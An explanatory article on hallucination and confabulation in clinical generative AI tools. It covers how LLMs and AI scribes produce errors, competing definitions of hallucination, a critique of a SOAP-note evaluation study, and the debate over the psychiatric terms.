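# Hallucination and confabulation in clinical AI tools: what they are, examples, and why they are hard to predict

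## How generative AI tools work in clinical care

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces new text, images or other content, usually in response to a typed request. In medicine it drafts consultation notes, summarizes patient records, answers clinicians' questions and writes reports on scans. Most of these tools run on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. The writing is fluent whether or not it is true. "Hallucination" is the broad term for plausible output that is false or unsupported.

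Physicians have adopted these tools quickly. In the American Medical Association's (AMA) *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February 2026, 72% of US physicians surveyed reported at least one use of AI in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The most common use was summarizing medical research and standards of care (39%), while 28% used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes. The AMA's list of uses also includes predicting health risks, which older kinds of AI can do, so 72% is best read as an upper limit on the use of generative tools. Doximity, a professional network for clinicians, found a similar share for note-taking, with 29% of the physicians it surveyed using voice-based documentation tools in January 2026, up from 20% in April 2025.

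### How an LLM writes

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Strictly, the units are tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) gives a rule of thumb of about 1,300 tokens for every 1,000 English words.

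Suppose an LLM is drafting a note and the text so far reads "She takes metformin 500 mg" (metformin is a common diabetes drug). The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. With invented numbers and very unlikely tokens left out, the list might be "twice" 0.60, "once" 0.30 and "three" 0.10. The program then draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, a step called sampling, so it picks "twice" about six times in ten. It adds the token to the note, and the model computes a new list from the longer text. After "twice", the most likely token by far is "daily". This cycle repeats until the note is complete. If the patient takes only one tablet a day, "twice" is wrong, but the sentence reads as well as the correct one would.

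Developers can make the draw more or less random through a setting called temperature. The program raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities in the example become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02; at a temperature of 2, they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At a temperature close to zero, the program picks the most likely token every time. Sharpton and colleagues suggest settings between 0 and 0.3 for factual work, because the output varies less from run to run. However, a lower temperature only makes the output more consistent. With the list above, a temperature near zero would give "twice" on every run, including for the patient who takes one tablet.

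### Training, prompts and retrieval

The probabilities depend partly on training. In pretraining, developers run text through the model, have it predict each next token, and adjust its parameters (the numbers inside the network) so that the correct token becomes more likely next time. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens (Jurafsky and Martin). Predicting text on that scale requires some knowledge of the subject as well as grammar. To continue "The square root of 4 is", a model needs some arithmetic, and to continue a sentence about metformin, it needs some information about how doctors usually prescribe the drug. Developers then train the model further on examples of instructions with good responses, and on pairs of answers labeled to show which one people or another model preferred.

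Training produces a set of parameters, and the model has no stored documents to consult. As Sharpton and colleagues point out, a model used on its own therefore cannot check a statement against the world. It also has no information about events after its training data end, such as a change to a guideline last month.

The other influence is the prompt, which is everything the model receives for the task, including the instructions, the question and the source. The source is the material the tool works from, such as a recording, a transcript or a patient record. If the prompt for the metformin note contains a transcript in which the patient says "just the one, with breakfast", a good model will raise the probability of "once", perhaps from 0.30 to 0.97. The remaining probability still partly reflects prescribing patterns learned in training. The finished sentence does not show which words are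 based on the transcript and which on those patterns.

A model's context window limits the combined length of the prompt and the output. Context windows have grown quickly, but Sharpton and colleagues warn that models use long inputs unevenly, so a document can fit in the window and still have little effect on the answer. This matters when a patient's record spans decades.

Many medical tools use retrieval, in which the software searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the prompt alongside the user's question before the model writes an answer. Basu and Huynh (2026), in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, reviewed 44 studies of ways to reduce false output, 18 of which dealt with retrieval. The collections included clinical guidelines, journal articles, textbooks and the patient's own record, and some systems combined a search for matching keywords with a search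 for similar meaning. Retrieval lets a hospital update the collection without retraining the model. However, the search may still return little of use on a rare condition, and the model may misread a good document.

Reasoning models add a different step by writing out intermediate working before they answer. According to Jurafsky and Martin, developers train them on multi-step problems with a clear right answer, such as those in mathematics or logic. The working consists of ordinary tokens, which become part of the text and so shape the answer that follows. Asked for a child's dose of paracetamol at 15 mg per kilogram, such a model might write down the child's weight, 20 kg, multiply, and arrive at 300 mg. Writing out the working helps with arithmetic and long chains of inference, but it does not correct wrong inputs. If the transcript wrongly gives the weight as 30 kg, correct multiplication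 produces a dose of 450 mg, which is 50% too high.

### Four kinds of tool

The same machinery sits inside products that differ a good deal in what goes in, what comes out and who reads it.

| Kind of tool | Input | Output | Usual first reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scribe | Audio of a consultation | Draft clinical note | The clinician who was in the room |
| Record summariser | A patient's stored health record | Summary, discharge letter or answer about the patient | A clinician who may never have met the patient |
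| Question-answering and decision-support tool | A question, often with details of a case | Answer, list of possible diagnoses or estimate of risk | A clinician or a patient |
| Image tool | A scan or a pathology slide | Draft report or a new image | A radiologist or pathologist |

The last column largely determines who could catch a mistake. Someone reading a scribe's draft heard the conversation an hour ago, whereas someone reading a record summary usually did not write the record and is using the tool to avoid reading it. Scott, Reddy and colleagues (2025) report in *Using generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* that clinicians can spend up to a third of an encounter with a new patient finding and digesting the record, and that generated summaries cut this time by around 20%. Clinicians save this time by doing less of the reading that would expose an error.

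Question-answering tools range from those that summarize the evidence on a treatment for a clinician, with references, to those that estimate what will happen to a patient. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* shows that an estimate needs little setup. The researchers used the LLMs unmodified, put up to 50 example cases into the prompt, and asked for a prediction on a new one. The longest prompts were under 16,000 tokens, an eighth of the models' context windows.

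Image tools mostly draft written reports for a specialist to correct. Generative models can also produce the image itself, for example by rebuilding a clean scan from noisy data, and errors then appear as incorrect anatomy in the scan.

Scott and colleagues rank clinical uses of generative AI by risk to patients, from documentation at the low end to advice on diagnosis, treatment and self-care at the high end. Australia's regulator similarly treats some decision-support tools as medical devices but exempts scribes. Ranking documentation as low risk makes sense if clinicians reliably correct the notes, but it seems less justified given that the next clinician will base decisions on them.

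### One consultation through a scribe

In a check-up of the kind described in KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist*, the patient agrees to be recorded, the doctor starts an app on a phone, and they talk for half an hour about arthritis, hot flashes and a relative's recent cancer. The doctor also listens over the carotid artery in the neck for a bruit, a murmur that can indicate narrowed arteries, and hears none. Something could go wrong at each stage.

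First, a microphone turns sound into an electrical signal, which the phone measures thousands of times a second. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, stresses that every later stage works only from the output of the stage before it. If the doctor listens to an artery and says nothing, the finding never enters the system, and neither does a nod, a wince or a swollen joint that nobody mentions. Dina Capalongo, the Pennsylvania doctor in the KFF Health News account, now speaks her examination findings aloud for this reason. Some doctors elsewhere wait until after sensitive examinations to add their findings, because a running commentary might frighten the patient.

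Next the audio becomes a transcript. With Abridge, the commercial scribe studied in *Effect of a generative artificial intelligence digital scribe*, the phone sends an encrypted recording to cloud servers, where a speech-recognition model turns it into text. This model also works with probabilities. More than one string of words may fit the same sounds, especially when people mumble, interrupt each other or use technical terms, so "no bruit" (pronounced roughly "broo-ee") could be transcribed wrongly. Kuhn cites a study of home-health visits in which speech recognition did worse for Black patients than for White patients. A transcript also leaves out how the words were spoken. Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at Kaiser Permanente, told HealthDay (2026) that with manic patients the manner of speaking matters more than the content, and that the scribe his employer provides handles those cues poorly.

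Software must also work out who spoke. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* examines an in-house scribe at Singapore General Hospital that labels the speaker and language of each word, because consultations there can mix languages. A wrong speaker label can change the meaning even when every word is transcribed correctly. The note can then list chest pain as the patient's complaint when the doctor only asked about it, or put a relative's cancer in the patient's own history.

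An LLM then drafts the note from a prompt containing the transcript and formatting instructions, such as which headings to use. It has to select, condense and rearrange half an hour of talk. It may leave out the carotid finding, which would be an omission, meaning that clinically relevant information in the source is missing from the output. It may reverse the finding and record a bruit. It may keep a dose that the patient mentioned early on and corrected ten minutes later. It may also add something, such as a referral to a neurologist that the doctor never mentioned, an example given by KFF Health News. Drafting can also remove errors that were in the transcript. In a simulated test of five scribes that Kuhn summarises, only about a fifth of the transcript errors reached the note.

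Finally, the clinician reads, edits and signs the draft, and is then responsible for its contents. This review is the last safeguard, and it is weakest against omissions, because nothing in the draft alerts the reader to a missing sentence. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told KFF Health News that "humans stink at maintaining vigilance over time". An error that survives review becomes part of the patient's record, and a record summariser that later repeats it will be reproducing its source correctly.

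### How older clinical software differs

For decades, most language software followed rules that people had written. Jurafsky and Martin date the dominance of this symbolic approach from about 1965 to the early 1990s. ELIZA, a 1966 program they describe, imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what the user typed and substituting words into stock replies. A simple prescribing alert also follows a written rule. It shows a warning if the record lists a penicillin allergy and the doctor orders amoxicillin, which is a penicillin.

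Such an alert can be wrong if someone entered the allergy in error or the rule is too broad. But it cannot report an allergy that isn't in the record, it gives the same result every time for the same record, and a programmer can open the rule and read it. A programmer cannot open an LLM and find a line that contains "metformin 500 mg twice daily".

Predictive AI lies between the two. It learns from data but returns a score or a category. Hospitals use it, for example, to flag patients at risk of sepsis. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI connected to their record systems, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. A sepsis score may be badly off, but because it is only a score, it cannot include a symptom that the patient never had.

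Current products often mix the approaches. Noteless, the scribe tested in *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, combines a speech-to-text model with several LLMs, a fixed prompt structure and supplementary rules. Such rules are good at controlling form, such as requiring the dose field to contain a number of milligrams, but the number can still be invented.

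## What counts as a hallucination

An invented dose in a clinical note is a hallucination by any definition, but many other faults are harder to classify. In *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 publications, Heydari and Alavi (2026) note that researchers have no agreed working definition, which makes it hard to compare studies or estimate how common hallucinations are. In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), the measured hallucination rate for the same 100 clinical notes fell by almost three quarters when the researchers relaxed their definition.

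The main definitions of hallucination differ in whether they compare the output with the source, the facts, the decisions it could affect, or what its reader would believe.

### Output that the source does not support

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines a hallucination in a summary as any words that the source article does not support, whether or not they are true. Trained annotators marked such words in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC news articles. The paper calls a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresents information in the source, and extrinsic if it adds information that is not there. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses slightly different definitions, in which intrinsic output contradicts the source and extrinsic output can be neither confirmed nor refuted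 from it.

If a patient says she takes one metformin tablet with breakfast, a note that lists the drug as "twice daily" contains an intrinsic hallucination. If the note adds that her mother had diabetes when nobody mentioned her mother, that is an extrinsic hallucination, even if it is correct.

A statement is faithful if it agrees with the source, and factual if it is true, whatever the source says. Maynez and colleagues give the example of an article that covers a London mayoral election without stating the year. One model's summary added "2016", which was correct, so this detail was factual but unfaithful. They considered such additions acceptable when they improve a summary. An unfaithful but true statement is more of a problem in a patient's record, because a later reader cannot tell where it came from.

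This definition is useful because people and software can check statements against it. *CuraView* (2026), which describes a system for finding errors in discharge summaries, considers only faithfulness because a checker can compare each statement with the patient's record. Annotators can also sort the errors by type. *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024) has categories for unsupported conditions, procedures, medications, numbers, times and places. One of its examples is "You were placed on antibiotics" in a summary for a patient who had received only blood thinners. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) uses the same scheme.

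However, "supported" can mean several things. Maynez and colleagues did not count paraphrases, or anything a reader could infer from the article, as hallucinations. Some later researchers have dropped this allowance. *AgenticSum* (2026) presents a system for summarizing clinical text that instructs an LLM to reject any statement that requires inference, clinical reasoning or prior medical knowledge. Read literally, this instruction would rule out replacing "hypertension" with "high blood pressure", since connecting the two takes some medical knowledge.

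### Output that is false

A clinician who asks a chatbot for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol gives it no source to be faithful to, so the natural test is whether the answer is true. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) describes how the meaning of "hallucination" widened to include factual errors as language models became more capable. Many researchers now use the word for any fluent content that is factually wrong, often without stating what they take the facts to be.

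A checker can look up a drug's maximum dose. It is harder to settle whether a frail 85-year-old should take a statin, because experts disagree. A checker also can't use a textbook to verify what a patient said on a particular day.

Some researchers require both faithfulness and factuality. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025), a response passes only if every relevant claim is supported by the input and medically sound. A response fails if it cites a diagnosis missing from the input or gets a contraindication wrong. Requiring both catches more errors than either test alone, but the resulting failure rate mixes invented patient history with incorrect pharmacology, which need different remedies.

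"Faithfulness" has more than one meaning. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) held a workshop on hallucinations in February 2025. According to its *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, which is not formal policy, participants used "faithfulness hallucinations" for statements that are accurate but outside the tool's intended scope or training data. A tool built to answer only from approved guidelines would produce one if it gave a correct answer from the model's general knowledge. The MHRA worries that nobody has assessed that general knowledge as a medical device.

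### Output that misleads

*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) defines a medical hallucination as "any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content", which it describes as incorrect or misleading information that could worsen clinical decisions and patient outcomes. It describes hallucinations in general as output that is factually wrong, logically inconsistent or poorly grounded in reliable sources.

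Some researchers want a separate definition of hallucination for medicine for two reasons. Clinical errors arise in specialized tasks, such as interpreting laboratory results, where a mistake can affect care immediately. The errors also use correct medical vocabulary and apparently coherent reasoning, which makes them hard to recognize without expertise.

Kim and colleagues sort medical hallucinations into factual errors, outdated references, spurious correlations, fabricated sources or guidelines, and incomplete chains of reasoning. Under this scheme, a model that reads a case correctly but reaches the wrong diagnosis has hallucinated, even if it invented nothing. "Medical hallucination" then comes close to meaning any harmful mistake by a medical AI. Such a broad definition suits someone who wants to collect every safety incident, but it is less useful for investigating causes, because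 a misquoted blood test and a poor diagnostic argument may have little in common. Rates are also difficult to measure in practice, since the assessor has to judge what might mislead someone.

### Errors that a reader would believe

Five scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, define hallucinations as plausible errors (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025, *Hallucinations in medical devices*). A model makes an error whenever its output h(x) for an input x differs from the correct output f(x). The definition builds on an earlier mathematical account that counts every such error as a hallucination. Plausibility is how likely a given reader is to accept the error as correct.

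They then divide hallucinations by their effect. An impactful hallucination makes the device perform worse at its task, and a benign one has no significant effect. A wrong kidney measurement in a report that a surgeon will use is impactful, whereas a wrong account of which arm the nurse used for the blood pressure cuff is probably benign. Errors that are obvious and that users can trace to a known fault in the device are not hallucinations.

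Granstedt and colleagues illustrate this with a diagram in which each point is an error made by a conventional or AI-enabled device, plotted by its impact and its plausibility. Every error above a plausibility threshold, τ, is a hallucination. The most worrying errors are high in both impact and plausibility.

The threshold depends on the reader and the task, so the same sentence can be a hallucination for a patient and an obvious mistake for a doctor. If a record summariser inserts a diagnosis that the patient never had, Granstedt and colleagues expect it to look plausible even to a doctor, unless that doctor knows the patient's history well. A false detail that is harmless in today's note may also become impactful next year, when another doctor uses it to choose a treatment.

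The diagram supports the claim that a device that makes fewer serious errors may still do more harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a conventional device makes 20 serious errors in 1,000 reports and readers catch 18 of them, leaving 2. An AI device makes only 8 in the same number of reports, but they look convincing and readers catch 3, leaving 5. Serious errors have fallen by 60%, but the number that could affect a patient has more than doubled. If n is the number of serious errors and d is the share that readers detect, the number that could affect a patient is n × (1 − d). To match the conventional device, readers of the AI device's reports would have to catch 6 of the 8 errors, or 75%.

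The arithmetic is sound, but it only shows that this outcome is possible. The diagram is a mock-up without measured data, and Granstedt and colleagues leave finding τ for particular uses to future studies. Detection also depends on more than plausibility, since a hurried clinician who signs without reading will miss even an absurd error. Still, an error rate alone doesn't measure how easily users can detect the errors. Participants in the MHRA workshop similarly complained that current risk frameworks do not account for how well users can detect hallucinations.

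### Seven hard cases

The table applies the four definitions to cases where they might give different results. In the last column, the reader is a clinician unless otherwise noted.

| Case | Unsupported by the source (Maynez and colleagues) | False about the world | Misleading medical content (Kim and colleagues) | Plausible error (Granstedt and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No leg swelling" written for "no edema" | No, but yes if the checker forbids inference | No, if her legs are normal | Yes, by their own example | Benign, if it is an error |
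| Hypertension inferred from lisinopril in a drug list | Yes | Only if the patient does not have it | If it could mislead | Only if wrong; impact depends on later care |
| A wrong diagnosis copied faithfully from the chart | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, judged against the patient; no, judged against the chart |
| A penicillin allergy left out of a summary | No | No | Arguably | Yes, if omissions count as errors; impactful |
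| The drug name Celexa misheard as Celebrex | Yes, judged against the recording; no, judged against the transcript | Yes | Yes | Yes; impactful if the clinician misses it |
| An outdated guideline given as current | No, if the tool retrieved it; otherwise there may be no source | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a reader who does not know of the update |
| Advice to put insulin on the skin to treat an infection and high blood sugar | Yes | Yes | Yes | No for a clinician; possibly for a patient |

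The leg-swelling case is one of the examples listed by Kim and colleagues. In the source, a woman with chest pain denied edema (swelling from excess fluid) and several other symptoms, and the model's summary says that she denied leg swelling. Kim and colleagues call leg swelling a hallucinated symptom because edema can affect any part of the body. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), which gives annotators rules for checking descriptions of ordinary images, likewise counts text that is more specific than the image allows. The added detail would be unsupported if the patient had reported edema, since the swelling could have been elsewhere, but a denial of edema covers the legs too. The summary does leave out the rest of her body, and "swelling" is a slightly looser word than "edema". Still, it is hard to think of a decision that the change would affect, so the case seems a poor fit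 even for the definition that Kim and colleagues give.

In the second case, hypertension is a positive claim that goes beyond the source. Many people take lisinopril for high blood pressure, but doctors also prescribe it for heart failure. Under the image rules, an annotator should accept "This is a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower is in the background, but reject "This is a beach in Thailand" for a beach that could be anywhere. Inferring hypertension from lisinopril falls between the two. The inference will usually be right, but when it is wrong, it will still seem plausible because lisinopril is on the list.

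A summariser that copies a mistaken diagnosis from its source will pass a faithfulness check, but the patient may still come to harm. Speech recognition can cause the same problem one stage earlier if it confuses Celexa, an antidepressant, with Celebrex, a painkiller. The note will agree with the transcript, so an evaluation that treats the transcript as the source will miss the error. Evaluators would need the recording to find it.

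Researchers disagree most about omissions. Maynez and colleagues marked only words that appeared in the summary, so their method would not count a missing allergy. (If the summary says "no known allergies", it contradicts the source and the omission has become an intrinsic hallucination.) Alshahrani and Behzad (2026), in a review of AI in medical imaging, include missed findings among hallucinations. The MHRA report counts omissions separately and describes how reducing one kind of error can increase the other. SmartGuideline, a tool that answers clinicians' questions from curated UK guidance, produced no major hallucinations in 333 tests but 35 omissions (10.5%). GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, produced six major hallucinations in 80 tests (7.5%) and no omissions. A table of hallucination rates would make SmartGuideline look perfect because it would leave out the omissions. These omissions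 are less dangerous than an allergy missing from a summary without warning, though, because the tool said it could not answer, even though the information was available, and a clinician can see that and work around it.

Whether a guideline is outdated can depend on where the reader works. In 2017 the main US guideline lowered the threshold for hypertension from 140/90 to 130/80 mm Hg, while European cardiologists have kept 140/90. A chatbot that gives 140/90 as the current threshold is therefore wrong for a reader in the US but not for one in Europe.

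The absurd insulin advice is one of Kim and colleagues' examples of medical hallucinations. Ji and colleagues would also count it, because their definition covers output that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". The MHRA report describes hallucinations as plausible-sounding inaccuracies in its text, but a caption lists "nonsensical outputs" among them. Only Granstedt and colleagues exclude absurd output on principle, and even they would have to count the insulin advice if the reader were a patient who believed it.

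### Clinical inference and the SOAP-note study

The problem in the lisinopril case extends to other diagnoses because clinical notes are full of inference. A standard SOAP note has four parts: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (what the doctor finds), assessment and plan. *Beyond Literal Summarization*, a preprint from the research group of Augnito, a medical speech-recognition company, argues that legitimate reasoning in such notes counts as hallucination under literal definitions.

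The Augnito researchers' main example is a man with burning pain in his upper stomach after meals who has taken ibuprofen almost daily for six months. The doctor stops the ibuprofen, starts a drug that reduces stomach acid and orders a test for *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that can cause ulcers. The doctor never says "peptic ulcer disease", but the LLM's note lists it in the assessment. The diagnosis is a hallucination under a literal rule that counts anything unsaid as one, but the researchers consider it valid clinical inference.

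To measure the difference, they collected 100 anonymized transcripts from several medical specialties and had an LLM write a SOAP note for each. A second LLM then acted as a judge and checked every claim in the notes. The researchers ran the judge in two versions:

- The literal version had to mark as hallucinated any claim that nobody had directly stated in the conversation.
- The inference-aware version had to accept paraphrases, brand and generic names for the same drug, standard summary phrases, and any inference that a trained clinician would reasonably draw. It could also look up medical terms, diagnosis codes and drug names in a knowledge base. It still had to reject contradictions, doses with no basis in the conversation, and tests that nobody had mentioned.

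The mean hallucination rate was 35.2% with the literal judge, 9.1% with the inference-aware judge, and 10.4% with human annotators. The researchers conclude that most of what the literal judge flagged was an artifact of its instructions.

They are clearly right about some of the flagged claims. The literal judge rejected "emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and "lisinopril" because the patient had used the brand name Zestril. It also failed to connect a penicillin allergy with the plan elsewhere in the note to avoid penicillin. These failures come from a rule much stricter than the one Maynez and colleagues proposed, which exempted paraphrases and inferences. But researchers do use rules this strict, as the *AgenticSum* instruction shows, and the resulting rates probably overstate how many errors a clinician would object to.

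The evidence for the looser rule is weaker. The study compares average rates, and two checkers can have similar averages while objecting to different claims. If a judge flags 9 claims in 100 and the annotators flag 10, the overlap could be anywhere from zero to nine claims. The researchers also changed the judge's instructions and gave it the knowledge base at the same time, so it's unclear which change made the difference. The paper doesn't give the number of annotators or their instructions. If they were also told to accept reasonable inferences, their agreement with the second judge is unsurprising.

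The example note gives further reason for caution. It gives the man's age as 54, which appears nowhere in the printed transcript. The patient says he smoked for about fifteen years, and the note records this as a "15 pack-year history", which would mean a pack a day for fifteen years, but nobody asked how much he smoked. The inference-aware judge accepted "in no acute distress" as a normal phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, but the transcript contains no vital signs. It also accepted a suggestion to consider referral to a specialist because guidelines recommend it, although the doctor never suggested it. The paper presents two fabrications, a family history of colorectal cancer and a sulfonamide allergy, as proof that this judge stays strict where it matters, but neither is in the printed note.

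The best argument for a strict rule is that the looser one tends to let through the errors a clinician is least likely to notice. The looser rule accepts whatever a trained clinician would find reasonable, which is close to what Granstedt and colleagues mean by plausible. For example, "in no acute distress" is true of most people in a doctor's office, so the judge would accept it even for a patient who was in distress, and the doctor probably would too.

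Another argument is that when a scribe writes "peptic ulcer disease", the note records a judgment in the doctor's name that the doctor may not have made. In this case the doctor seems to have suspected an ulcer but wanted tests first, and the note gives the diagnosis without a "possible" or "suspected". Helsedirektoratet's *Assessments related to medical equipment with generative AI conducted by FDA*, a Norwegian government summary, reports an FDA example of a hallucination in which a tool summarizing a consultation adds a false diagnosis that was never discussed. Because the example specifies a false diagnosis, a correct inference might not count as a hallucination, but a tool that suggests diagnoses has moved from documentation into decision support. The MHRA workshop called this "function creep".

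Earlier evidence also supports some strictness. When Maynez and colleagues checked the extrinsic additions in their news summaries, over 90% were wrong. We can infer little about current models from that figure, because the systems they tested are long obsolete and the ones with more pretraining already made a larger share of correct additions. Still, the result shows that evaluators should not assume an addition is correct just because it sounds informed.

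A literal rule also has drawbacks. If a third of a note's claims carry a warning and most of the warnings are about synonyms, clinicians will soon stop reading the warnings. The Augnito researchers also fear that training models to follow such a rule will make their notes faithful but clinically incomplete. A reasonable compromise, which the study did not test, is to accept paraphrases and label inferences, so that the doctor sees "possible peptic ulcer disease (not stated in the visit)" as a suggestion to confirm or delete.

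### What each definition is good for

For AI scribes and record summarisers, the most useful test is whether the source supports what the tool wrote. The source is available, the result is reproducible, and the reader of a note mainly wants to know what happened to the patient. Anyone who reports a hallucination rate using this test needs to state whether the source was the recording or the transcript and how much inference the checker allowed, and to count omissions separately.

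Question-answering tools need a test of factuality, because an answer that perfectly matches an outdated guideline does not help the patient. If the tool retrieves documents, evaluators can also test whether its answers are faithful to them. Developers need to improve the document collection when an answer faithfully repeats a bad document, and the model when it departs from a good one.

Kim and colleagues' definition works best for incident reporting and for deciding which errors to fix first. The MHRA report similarly classifies a hallucination as major if it could plausibly mislead clinical decision-making, and minor otherwise.

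The FDA scientists' definition is the hardest to apply, because only a study with real readers can show what they will believe. It is also the only definition that would help a hospital find out that a tool makes rare errors nobody catches. The other definitions are still needed, because an evaluator has to compare the output with the source or the facts to establish that it contains an error before testing whether anyone would notice.

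## What confabulation means in psychiatry and in AI

AI researchers borrowed the word "hallucination" from the study of the mind, and some clinicians think they should have borrowed "confabulation" instead. The dispute is partly about which metaphor misleads people less. The choice of word also matters in practice, because some researchers use "confabulation" for every plausible falsehood and others reserve it for one kind, which software can sometimes detect.

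### The psychiatric meanings

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, such as hearing a voice when no one is speaking. Hallucinations can be a symptom of schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or Parkinson's disease. *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) notes that people with no diagnosis have them too, for example after a bereavement.

A confabulation is a false memory that someone produces without intending to deceive. It is typical of Korsakoff syndrome, a memory disorder caused by a lack of thiamine, usually after years of heavy drinking. For example, a man who has spent a month on a hospital ward might describe a day at the office when asked what he did yesterday. He believes what he says, and the details may come from real days at that office years ago. Confabulation also occurs in dementia and after strokes and head injuries.

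The second definition is not fully settled. Pantsar and Fabry cite researchers who also find confabulation in young children, hypnotized adults and healthy volunteers in experiments on decision-making. Some definitions concern memory, while others cover any sincere statement that the evidence doesn't support.

### The argument for "confabulation"

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, make the fullest clinical case for changing the word. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

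1. A hallucination is a conscious sensory experience with no external stimulus.
2. LLMs have no sensory experiences, and there is no current evidence that any AI is conscious.
3. An LLM therefore cannot hallucinate.
4. People who confabulate make up details under the influence of their knowledge, expectations and situation, and do not recognize that the details are wrong.
5. An LLM also makes up details, using patterns from its training data and the context of the question.
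6. "Confabulation" is therefore the more accurate word, and accuracy matters in medicine because misunderstandings become harder to correct over time.

The first three steps hold up well for a chatbot, provided that "hallucinate" keeps its psychiatric meaning. The fifth is weaker. Smith and colleagues say one advantage of "confabulation" is that it doesn't imply consciousness or subjective experience, but they define it as the production of a false memory. Remembering something that happened to you seems to require experience as much as hearing a voice does. If a chatbot's lack of experience rules out "hallucination", it seems to rule out "confabulation" too.

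Confabulation often follows damage to the brain's right hemisphere, and they also compare an LLM to a left hemisphere working alone, fluent and overconfident. A clinician who reviews the output would do the right hemisphere's usual job. The analogy is a vivid argument for human review, but it doesn't show which errors the reviewer will miss.

Another argument for "confabulation," which Smith and colleagues do not make, concerns stigma. Joseph Thornton, a psychiatrist at the University of Florida, wrote in a 2023 letter to *JAMA Internal Medicine* that the term matches clinical usage and avoids further stigmatizing people who experience hallucinations. He was responding to an article by Teva Brender, an internist at the University of California, San Francisco, who agreed that the AI use of "hallucination" is stigmatizing and should end. However, Brender pointed out that "without the intention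 of deceit" is an odd phrase to apply to software, since it suggests that software could have intentions.

The objections to step 5 don't affect the stigma argument, because it doesn't depend on how LLMs work. But people with dementia and brain injuries confabulate, so if naming a software fault after a symptom demeans the patients who have it, "confabulation" would demean a different group of patients. The new word might still do less harm, since it seems plausible that the public already associates hallucinations with madness and has barely heard of confabulation. That difference would shrink if the new word caught on.

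### How well the two words fit

The philosophers Pantsar and Fabry conclude that neither "hallucination" nor "confabulation" helps anyone understand a chatbot's mistakes. They say a metaphor works if we can use something we understand to make sense of something we don't. It can fail because the two things are too different, because their parts don't correspond, or because the familiar thing is itself unclear. They argue that "hallucination" fails in all three ways, because chatbots have no conscious experience, writing is an action and not a perception, and scientists disagree about what hallucinations are.

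They find "confabulation" unclear too, and then consider a narrower definition that covers only memory. Under this definition, someone seems to remember an event from their own past, but the apparent memory has no real connection to anything that happened to them. A chatbot has no personal past, so an LLM that gives the wrong dose of metformin is not misremembering a time it prescribed the drug.

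This objection is strong against the memory-only version, but clinicians also use the word for false statements about general knowledge, such as history. A patient who invents an answer about a war is closer to a chatbot that invents one about a drug. Another reply, from Pantsar and Fabry, is that people confabulate partly to make sense of themselves and their lives, and there is no evidence that a chatbot does anything similar. So the resemblance is mostly in the output, since both the patient and the chatbot give a fluent, false answer where "I don't know" would have been better.

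"Hallucination" fits some other medical tools better than it fits chatbots. If a speech-recognition model writes a sentence during a silence, it has transcribed speech that never occurred. An image tool that rebuilds a clean scan from noisy data may add a lesion that isn't in the patient. In both cases, the software processes a signal from the world and outputs something that wasn't in it, which is close to a perception without a stimulus.

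Pantsar and Fabry discuss only text, but they expect their points to apply to models that handle images and sound. Their point about consciousness does apply to those models, but their point about action applies less easily, because transcribing a recording is much more like hearing than like composing an answer.

### Keeping "hallucination", or choosing a ruder word

The best reason to keep the term "hallucination" is that people already know it. Smith and colleagues concede this and call "confabulation" less evocative. A hospital that asks staff to report "confabulations" will have to explain the word first, and a doctor who searches the literature for it will miss most of the relevant studies.

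Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, trace the technical use of "hallucination" to systems that filled in ungrounded details, sometimes by design. They accept that metaphors need care, but they think the word spread because it points to something important. Readers understand many other borrowed terms, such as "computer virus", without taking them literally.

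This defense works less well in medicine, though, because clinicians use the word literally every day. "The note contains hallucinations" could be a complaint about an AI scribe or a description of a patient's symptoms. The confusion could be serious in psychiatry, where a scribe might well make up a hallucination for a patient who never had one, so that the word describes both the scribe's error and the false symptom.

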